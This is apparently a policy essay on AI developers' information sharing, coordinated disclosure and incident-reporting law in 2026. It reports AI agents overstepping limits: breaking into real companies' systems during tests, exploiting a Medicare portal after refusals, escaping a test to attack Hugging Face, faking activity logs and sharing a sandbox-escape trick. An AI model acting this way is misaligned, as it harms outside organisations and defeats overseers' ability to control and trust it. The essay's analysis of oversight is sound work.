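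The companies have a security argument. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once its developer releases it openly. The companies also have an equally clear commercial motive. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. A cheap Chinese copy would take customers from OpenAI even if it had excellent safeguards.

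The sharing has some value despite its mixed motive. Companies that have learned to compare suspicious accounts to detect distillation could use the same method to catch someone who asks three chatbots for different parts of a biological weapon. But distillation is an easy case, because the wrongdoer is an outsider and the companies are the victims. Their cooperation against it is weak evidence that any of them would report its own mistake.

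### The intrusions during Irregular's tests

Several of the Forum's members had made nearly the same mistake in 2026, through a shared contractor. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, runs simulated hacking tests on frontier developers' models before release. In August, it admitted in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its test environments had internet access by accident and that models had attacked real systems as a result.

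In Anthropic's case, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look. In four of the runs, the fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real internet domain. Something very similar happened with Google's Gemini in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and guessed a password to get into the real company's service. In two other cases, it searched the web for the company's name, found login credentials in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems.

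OpenAI also had a case at Irregular. The Record attributes it, like Anthropic's and Meta's, to a misconfigured test environment. Meta disclosed its case in August. It said its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Developers cannot warn each other about incidents that their monitoring misses. A short warning that Irregular's test machines could reach the internet, and that some of the fictional targets had real namesakes, could have prevented a repeat. But nobody was able to send one in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had entered knew of the break-ins until late July, and Irregular did not know about the misconfiguration either.

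It is less clear when Google noticed. If its staff knew in May, they could have warned Irregular and the other developers two months before anyone else discovered the problem. They knew by the end of July, because Irregular says it told all the affected developers then. Google publicly confirmed the intrusions about seven weeks later, on 18 September, and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president for security, said Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with its partner on changes to the tests.

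Google did not announce the case because its safety measures had worked. Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had entered a real company's system, and Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. That may be a fair reason not to alarm the public, but it is a weak justification for not telling other developers, whose models might continue, as Claude did.

OpenAI had an even better opportunity, because its staff had seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May. The technical cause differed from the one at Irregular, but a short message telling the other members that models under test were getting online, and asking them to check their logs, would have covered both cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's public disclosure. With such a message, Anthropic could have started that search in June. But OpenAI's leaders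 would first have had to understand what their own staff had found.

Anthropic warned Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told its affected customers at about the same time. But no warning through the Frontier Model Forum is publicly known. The Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on distillation and several papers on thresholds, but by 10 September it had nothing on the intrusions. Members may have used the Forum's private channel, but if they did so before 21 July, that was not what prompted Anthropic to look.

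One reason may be that a contractor's misconfigured machine does not fit any of the agreement's three categories, which are flaws in models, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum could add a fourth category for failures in testing and containment, and invite contractors to take part. A firm that tests models for four developers can see a common fault before any of them does, although its contracts may forbid it to tell one customer about another. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total.

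### Testing each other's models

Companies can also look for problems in a competitor's model instead of waiting to hear about them. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in summer 2025 and both published their results on 27 August. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the tests would measure the model itself.

OpenAI's staff tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, schemed against the people in charge of them, or kept to their developer's instructions when a user contradicted them. The Claude models did well at putting the developer's instructions ahead of the user's but less well at resisting jailbreaks. They declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in the tests for made-up facts, whereas OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

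Anthropic's staff tested those two models, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for traits including flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. They found that o3 behaved at least as well as their own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests.

With this kind of sharing, unlike the Forum's, the company with the problem doesn't have to volunteer it, and outsiders can read the results. Both companies published findings that made their own models look worse, which may reassure readers who suspect competitors of looking for flattering comparisons. A more serious limitation than possible bias is that the tests covered only released models, so they could not have revealed a risk in a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Testing each other's unreleased models would find more,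 but few companies will want to show a competitor their next product. They could more easily give access to an outside evaluator that has no products of its own.

### How cybersecurity companies share

US banks, power companies and other critical industries have pooled warnings since the late 1990s through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A bank that receives a new kind of malicious email can send the centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the attachment. Other banks can then block both within minutes, without knowing which bank was the target. Senders use colour labels to show how widely recipients may share the information.

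The Forum's second category, threats to models, suits this method well because an internet address means the same thing to every recipient and reporting an attacker embarrasses no one. US law also has an antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which the article in Lawfare suggests as a template for AI safety. The existing exemption probably covers hacking techniques, but probably not findings about a model's knowledge of biological viruses.

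Other findings are harder to share in this way. The centre for banks has thousands of members, so an anonymous report stays anonymous. In a group with six members, a description of what a model did may be enough to identify the company that made it. A bank's warning is also usually about someone else's crime, whereas many of the most useful warnings between AI developers would be about the sender's own product or carelessness.

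### Telling a working scheme from a nominal one

A sharing scheme that works should leave traces even if the warnings themselves stay secret:

- Members hear about an incident before the public does.
- Some warnings are about the sender's own mistakes.
- Most members send warnings as well as receiving them.
- Recipients search their logs or change a safeguard, and tell the sender what they found.
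- A failure that one member has reported becomes rarer at the others.

The Forum could publish figures on most of these without revealing sensitive details. For instance, it might report that five members had sent 40 warnings in a year, typically nine days after discovery, and that 15 of the warnings had led a recipient to change something. A count alone would be easy to inflate with trivial jailbreaks, so the figures should also show how severe the findings were. The new rating scale could be used for hacking jailbreaks, but it doesn't yet cover other findings.

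If a sharing scheme exists only in name, members mostly circulate what they have already published, and they learn of one another's failures from the news. In July 2026, Anthropic learned from a public statement that it should check its tests. The simplest way to tell whether a scheme is working would be to ask each of the other five members, after the next incident, when it first heard and from whom.

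## Warning the organisations that must act on the risk

Sharing findings only among AI developers can leave a risk unaddressed, because often only other organisations can fix it. If a model can break into a hospital's network through a flaw in its software, the software's maker has to fix the flaw and the hospital has to install the fix. If a model can help design a dangerous protein, the companies that manufacture DNA have to recognise and refuse orders for the DNA that encodes it. Many of these organisations have no AI specialists and no regular contact with a frontier developer.

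Computer security has an established procedure for such warnings, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it, gives them time to do so and only then publishes. A flaw that defenders do not yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to respond.

The finder has to decide whom to tell first. A small group is less likely to leak the details, but everyone outside it stays exposed. It usually makes sense to start with an organisation whose repair protects many others, such as the maker of a widely used program. But if somebody has already broken in, the finder should tell the victim at once. The finder must also decide how long to withhold the details. The owner of a vulnerable website may only need to know that it should go offline tonight, and the technical explanation can follow. Some material stays dangerous after a repair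 is released, because not everyone will have installed it. The finder can keep that material, which also lets it control who can check its claims, or hand it to a third party that vets anyone who requests it.

### The weakness in DNA screening

Laboratories that want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist manufacturer. Manufacturers check that their customers are legitimate and run software that compares each order with known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it would probably still work but the software would not recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens this to paraphrasing a sentence. The two men generated thousands of versions of one well-known toxin, entirely on a computer.

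Nobody could recall the AI tools, which were open source, so the defence had to come from the manufacturers and the firms that write their screening software. In Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2025), a podcast, four of the researchers explained whom they told and when:

1. Two large manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Horvitz approached their leaders and asked them to run the rewritten sequences through their screening. Thousands passed undetected. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, puts the number of companies in this test at four.
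2. A few trusted contacts, including White House biosecurity officials. One of them advised Horvitz against distributing the paper he had written about the finding.
3. Specialists who could build and test a repair. They came from makers of screening software, such as RTX BBN Technologies, as well as from manufacturers and research organisations.
4. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. The team briefed it in about July 2024 and told members where to get the updated software.
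5. The public. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, came out in December 2024 and a fuller paper in the journal *Science* in October 2025.

Jacob Beal of RTX BBN asked early on whom the team could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone able to reproduce the experiment within a few hours might as well be told, because keeping it from them would protect nobody.

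Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But the team had results for only one toxin, so they moved on to 72 proteins: 62 controlled toxins and ten proteins from viruses. They generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand rewritten versions of each. Before the patches, the screening tools varied widely in how well they detected these versions, and in some cases they flagged almost none of those most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work. The team used computer predictions of each version's shape to judge whether it was likely to work, so the results do not show how many would have been toxic.

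About nine months passed between the first patches and the briefing of the consortium. A manufacturer that used a patched platform was safer without having to know why, but one that ran its own software had no reason to change it. The team could have briefed the consortium sooner, but that would have meant telling more than 40 organisations about a weakness before anyone had properly tested the repair. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, recalls that members were grateful to learn of the problem and its solution together. His account is plausible, although he was also one of the researchers and so not a fully neutral witness.

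Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, much longer than the repair. Some experts told the team never to share such information, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. When the team submitted its paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for details the researchers had deliberately left out.

The solution was to give the sensitive part to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit group. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, described how the researchers sorted the material. For each item, they asked whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was for someone who set up the open-source tools alone. If not, they published it, and the 2025 paper contains a lot that the preprint had left out. The rest went into three tiers of increasing sensitivity:

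- the rewritten sequences
- the same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software had caught
- the code that produced them

Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and either a recognisable institution behind them or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. The arrangement has no end date. Because IBBIS decides who gets access, Microsoft does not choose who may check its work, although IBBIS is not a complete outsider, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper.

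The patches protect only against orders that someone screens. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes adoption of screening as still limited, with cost as a major barrier. The patches will also become less effective as AI tools improve. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a later, harder test in which two of four patched tools performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after more upgrades. Diggans would like someone to repeat the whole exercise every six months.

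### The Medicare portal

OpenAI handled a simpler warning much worse. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it turned to a website with statistics from Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. The website refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account. It read internal files and saved a small test file there.

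OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. But the flaw was more serious than the theft of a few files, because Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not take it offline until 15 September. For 88 days, anyone else who discovered the flaw might have used it.

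Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which make it possible to account for most of that time:

| Period (Australian dates) | Length | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed the intrusion |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone |
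| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | A weekend passed, and then staff checked that the flaw was real |

The government therefore heard 83 days after the intrusion, or 84 counting from the American date.

The longest delay came from a failure to detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why its own systems missed it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching the records of billions of training and test runs, and it found the intrusion during that search. By early October, the search was costing the company more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry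 that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and conceded that it should have told them much sooner. OpenAI may well have had questions about why its agent behaved as it did, but Services Australia did not need the answers. It needed to know that strangers could give its server instructions, and OpenAI could have told it that in one sentence. OpenAI had already sent a warning of that kind in July, when it reported the flaw in JFrog's software the day after taking the affected server offline. One difference is that the report to JFrog was about someone else's mistake, while the email to Australia also had to admit OpenAI's own. Microsoft's researchers had no such admission to make,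 because they had found their weakness in a study without breaking into anyone's systems.

OpenAI also sent its warning to a poor address. The inbox was suitable for reporting software flaws, but staff checked it once a day and had no reason to expect news that a foreign company's AI agent had entered a government system. OpenAI could have written to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, at the same time. Services Australia told the directorate about the incident on 15 September, about half an hour before the portal went offline.

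The government caused some of the later delay. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, and the prime minister's office learned of it only on 19 September. By that date, the agency's security chief had still not told Australia's AI Safety Institute. He was handling the break-in as an ordinary cyber incident, and a member of the minister's staff had to suggest telling the institute, adding that people would ask when it had been told.

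Staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The security chief planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about it until both sides agreed. Governments can have good reasons for wanting this, such as time to look for other intrusions, but they can also want to avoid embarrassment. If a developer promises not to publish until the victim agrees, the victim can keep other organisations from learning that they should check their own websites. A fixed publication date would prevent that. In the end, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, nine days after the portal went offline.

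Australia is reviewing its procedures and considering a duty to report such incidents. OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By early October, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Giving defenders a head start

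A developer whose model can find thousands of software flaws may struggle to report each one. It can instead give the software's maintainers access to the model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced at the start of April 2026 but withheld from the public. Nearly 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, joined its access programme, Project Glasswing. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* reported that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

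A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and other developers will probably have one before long. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get early access and can search first. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by May, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026). But a flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Overworked volunteers maintain some of the most widely used programs, and a list of 500 flaws may be more than they can deal with.

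The head start also varied, from about nine weeks for the first partners to seven days for those that joined in June. On 2 June, Anthropic opened the programme to more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* counted about 150 newcomers, while PYMNTS gave 150 as the new total. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). After that, the newcomers depended on those safeguards to keep the same skills from attackers while they finished their repairs.

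OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak, through which it plans to widen access to its models for cyber defence and relax some of their safeguards.

In both cases, the developer decides who gets protection first. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also required partners to meet its security standards. These criteria are sensible, but nobody outside the company had to approve them. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that organisations in India had to wait until June, when only a few, all unnamed, were given access. A hostile newsletter by alimcforever, *Anthropic Said Mythos Is "Too Dangerous to Release"*, objects that Anthropic gave the model to JPMorgan Chase without consulting regulators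 or the people most exposed to its effects. Destroying the model, as the newsletter would have preferred, would have protected nobody once a competitor built something similar, but the complaint about consultation is fair.

The choice of partners matters more when they repair systems that only they run than when they repair software that others install. When Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no partners. When a bank fixes a flaw in its own payment system, it protects itself and its customers, but not a rival bank without access. The old Medicare portal was like the bank's system because no other company's update would have repaired it. No developer would have put it high on a list of critical software.

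Governments could choose some of the organisations. In May, President Trump was expected to sign an order that would have let the US government tell critical institutions about flaws found by AI models before those models were publicly released. Engadget reported that he and the technology industry had objections, and the signing was postponed. A government would also favour some organisations over others, and the US government would probably not start with hospitals in India. Developers could at least publish their criteria and reserve some places for organisations nominated by national cyber agencies or by the centres through which banks and utilities already share warnings.

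### The open letter on cyber defence

Hospitals, water companies and local governments are among the organisations least likely to get early access, and they feature prominently in OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, reported its publication on 27 August. OpenAI led the effort and nearly 130 organisations signed, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, several security companies, Capital One, Mastercard and Visa.

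The signatories expect attacks that use AI to become far more common within months. They want governments to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money. They want AI developers to provide funding, practical help and access to their models, and to invest in private disclosure and verified fixes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* points out that the letter gives no specific sums. Mediafax's *Timpul se scurge pentru securitatea cibernetică*, a Romanian report, adds that many signatories sell the kind of tools they recommend and that these tools are not always easy to get.

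The letter's advice can be sound even if its signatories have a commercial interest, and one of their proposals would make the results easier to judge. The signatories ask security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they have protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Early access programmes could report the same things alongside the number of flaws found.

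When OpenAI published the letter, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least 15 days. OpenAI took another two weeks to tell Australia. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines for a related kind of warning. From 11 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, manufacturers of digital products must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. But the duty falls on the manufacturer, so it would not have required OpenAI to warn a government about a flaw in the government's own website.

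## Reporting to governments

Incident reporting laws exist so that governments learn of serious failures even when companies would prefer to keep them quiet. Such laws are very new for frontier AI. As recently as March 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found no concerted US effort to collect AI incidents and learn from them. California and the EU now have reporting laws for frontier developers, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Australia announced plans for one on 10 November 2026. But it is doubtful that any law in force required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and even more doubtful that any required it to report the wiki incident.

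The developer is the first to judge whether the law requires it to report an incident. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff handle incidents under an internal plan with broad definitions, then analyse whether any law requires a report. If they decide that none does, officials may never learn of that decision and so never check it. What governments learn therefore depends heavily on how each law defines a reportable incident.

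### What the four regimes require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on actual harm (DLA Piper, 2025). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines in days (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. For general-purpose models, it has published a reporting template.

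AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. IRMI describes the reporting rules in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the regulator. Australia has no draft bill yet, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises what its government has announced.

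| | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | Australia (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code also has a deadline for cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | The same four kinds | "Incidents", still undefined |
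| Deadline | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Rapidly" |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | The Australian Government |
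| Confidentiality | Confidential, but the EU may share information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement | Exempt from public records law; the state may pass reports to other authorities | Exempt from public records law; the office may pass reports to other authorities | Not announced |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | "Significant" |
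| Do lessons reach other developers? | Not routinely | Only through an anonymised annual summary for state leaders, from 2027 | Only through a similar summary with recommendations, from 2028 | Not announced |

A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU and up to $1 million in California. Both state laws require every frontier developer to report, but only large ones can be fined, which in California means those with revenue above $500 million.

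The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a company can investigate for weeks before it concludes that it has discovered one. New York's deadline can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves much less room for a slow investigation.

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face attack

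On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. The article gives his conclusion without the legal reasoning. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had tested the attack against the law in July, and most of the answer is clear from the four clauses:

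- **Stolen or altered model weights.** Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Someone must access, change or steal them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury must result. The attack injured nobody.
- **A catastrophe.** The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. That is a fair description of the attack, but the law also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
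- **Loss of control.** OpenAI plausibly lost control of its agents, but this clause again requires death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** This clause requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause could have applied, and all of its conditions must be met. Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR and Redwood later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue, but Snow spoke 16 days before that report. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, since OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, not testing whether its models would deceive it.

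The remaining condition is an increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial harm and was far from a disaster that kills dozens of people. But hundreds of agents had broken out of a test and attacked a company without anyone asking them to, and it is hard to think of much better evidence of increased risk short of a disaster. In September, an Office of Emergency Services spokesperson told Mission Local that the Act is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but unlike in most such incidents, the attacker here was the company's own product.

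Arnold and Llerena also object that officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, until someone has investigated. Reporting under the law therefore depends on facts that the reports are meant to provide.

The answer would have been the same under New York's version of the law, because its definition of a critical safety incident is identical. It would also have been the same under a similar law passed in Illinois.

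### How the threshold became so high

California's legislature narrowed the law before passing it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers weakened the provision on hacking so that it applied only when someone suffered physical harm. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* also says late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury". New York's original bill would have required developers to report events even if they only had the potential to cause serious harm, but the final version adopted California's definition.

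Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed it, now wants the law that replaced it strengthened.

Officials in California cannot easily lower the threshold themselves. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust parts of the law by regulation, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York, by contrast, gave its new office the authority to make rules.

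Congress could change how developers report in both states, because both state laws let officials accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI oversight and reporting, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes.

### What OpenAI's notices to the EU achieved

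OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, although it is unclear whether the company had to. The attack looks like a cybersecurity breach, which the code requires providers to report within five days. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff connected the attack with their agents, the deadline would have been 25 July. But TNW points out that the Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the attack.

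The notice gave the Commission an account of the attack and a reason to ask questions. The EU does not require an independent investigation after such a notice, so METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them. OpenAI also did not have to tell other developers what it had learned. GovAI criticises the absence of both requirements.

OpenAI also filed a report about the wiki with the EU. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this in September but would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which legal duty the report was meant to meet.

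It is hard to find a rule in the code that fits this incident. The agents' posts killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and junk pages on a dormant wiki hardly count as serious harm to property. The rule on cybersecurity breaches comes closest, because the agents tried to exploit vulnerabilities in the site. But OpenAI disputes that this was hacking, and there is no evidence that the agents stole anything. If the agents were running on an unreleased model, the Act may not have applied.

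Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, which suggests the Commission is reading the reports carefully. Since August, it has also been able to fine a provider for supplying incomplete information. But it cannot easily enforce a deadline on a report that the company may have filed voluntarily.

California's law did not cover the wiki incident either, according to Mission Local. The agents cheated and shared a trick for getting round their sandbox, but posts on a disused website are weak evidence of increased catastrophic risk. New York's law uses an identical definition, so it would not have covered the incident. Whether Australia's planned reporting duty would cover either incident will depend on how the government defines "incident" and whether the duty extends to events in other countries.

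The wiki posts were nevertheless the more useful warning. OpenAI seems to have found them by 22 June, when most of the agents' editing stopped. If they had been reportable from that day, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 25 June and California's 15-day deadline on 7 July, both before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. An official who had read about the sandbox trick might have asked whether other agents were getting online, but nobody outside the company had the chance to. The question might have changed nothing, since OpenAI's staff knew more than any official would have and still resumed the test.

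### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief of 18 September 2026 recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
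6. pilot safe harbours, which protect a company that reports early and candidly from some legal consequences
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and see that the whole industry learns the lessons

The proposals for tracing agents and preserving data should be the least controversial. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, and Anthropic found its own break-ins only because it had kept records of its old tests. The proposals on near misses, unreleased models and safe harbours are harder to turn into workable law.

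### Near misses

The early signs of the Hugging Face attack would all have counted as near misses at most. In late May, staff saw agents with forbidden internet access, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken control of a server. A law that requires reports only after an injury or a billion dollars in damage doesn't cover such events, and by the time it applies, the government will usually have heard about the disaster from the news.

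The Frontier Model Forum accepts that near misses can be relevant to safety but thinks voluntary channels suit them better. It warns that broad definitions will produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that companies will interpret vague definitions differently. It also points out that a duty to report does not give the recipient the ability to respond.

The worry about overload is reasonable, given Axios' figure of tens of thousands of problematic incidents. If developers reported 30,000 a year and an official spent an hour on each, the office would need about 18 full-time staff to handle them. Most of the reports would concern failed attempts that hurt no one.

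However, voluntary channels did not prevent the July attack. Lawmakers could instead keep the numbers down by choosing facts that an engineer can check quickly. For instance, a developer might have to report whenever a model:

- reaches a network or system that staff meant to keep closed to it
- enters or alters an outsider's system without permission
- falsifies or hides records of its own actions
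- keeps running after staff have tried to stop it

OpenAI would then have had to report what its staff saw in May and on 5 July. The Medicare breach and the break-ins during Irregular's tests would also have required reports. Developers would not have had to report the agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email but never ran them, or thousands of failed attempts to leave a sandbox. A developer could instead report the total number of such cases and the number of runs every three months.

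Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest basing the duty to report on what is most likely to change officials' understanding of a risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards. They argue that a law can cover many more events if each report is short, and that it can keep narrow definitions for the duties that take a lot of work.

### Training, testing and internal use

California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so the reporting duty also covers unreleased models. The state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The EU's law is weaker in this respect because its duties begin only when a model is placed on the market.

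A law that stops there misses models when they can be most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena note that developers are usually the first to use their own models, and the versions they use internally may be more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards, as in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, which makes it difficult to decide what companies should have to report. If a company builds a task that a model can solve only by escaping from its sandbox, an escape is a test result, and a law that made the company report it would discourage it from running the test. California therefore excludes from reporting deception that occurs during evaluations designed to elicit it. But a model in an escape test might get out of the real sandbox as well as the pretend one. It would be better to exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test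 environment.

A badly designed reporting duty can also give companies a reason to assess risks less often or less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena warn that this incentive arises when companies have to report only what their own risk assessments reveal and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

### Leaks, lawyers and rushed reports

A report describing an unrepaired security flaw would be useful to a criminal, and a government office that collects such reports is an obvious target. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law because it acknowledged that disclosure could threaten public safety. A developer could reduce the risk further by leaving out the technical details of an attack until someone has fixed the flaw.

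Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether companies obey the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The state's first annual summary may not make this clear, because officials must anonymise and aggregate what they publish. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to leave out most of the useful information to avoid identifying the companies involved.

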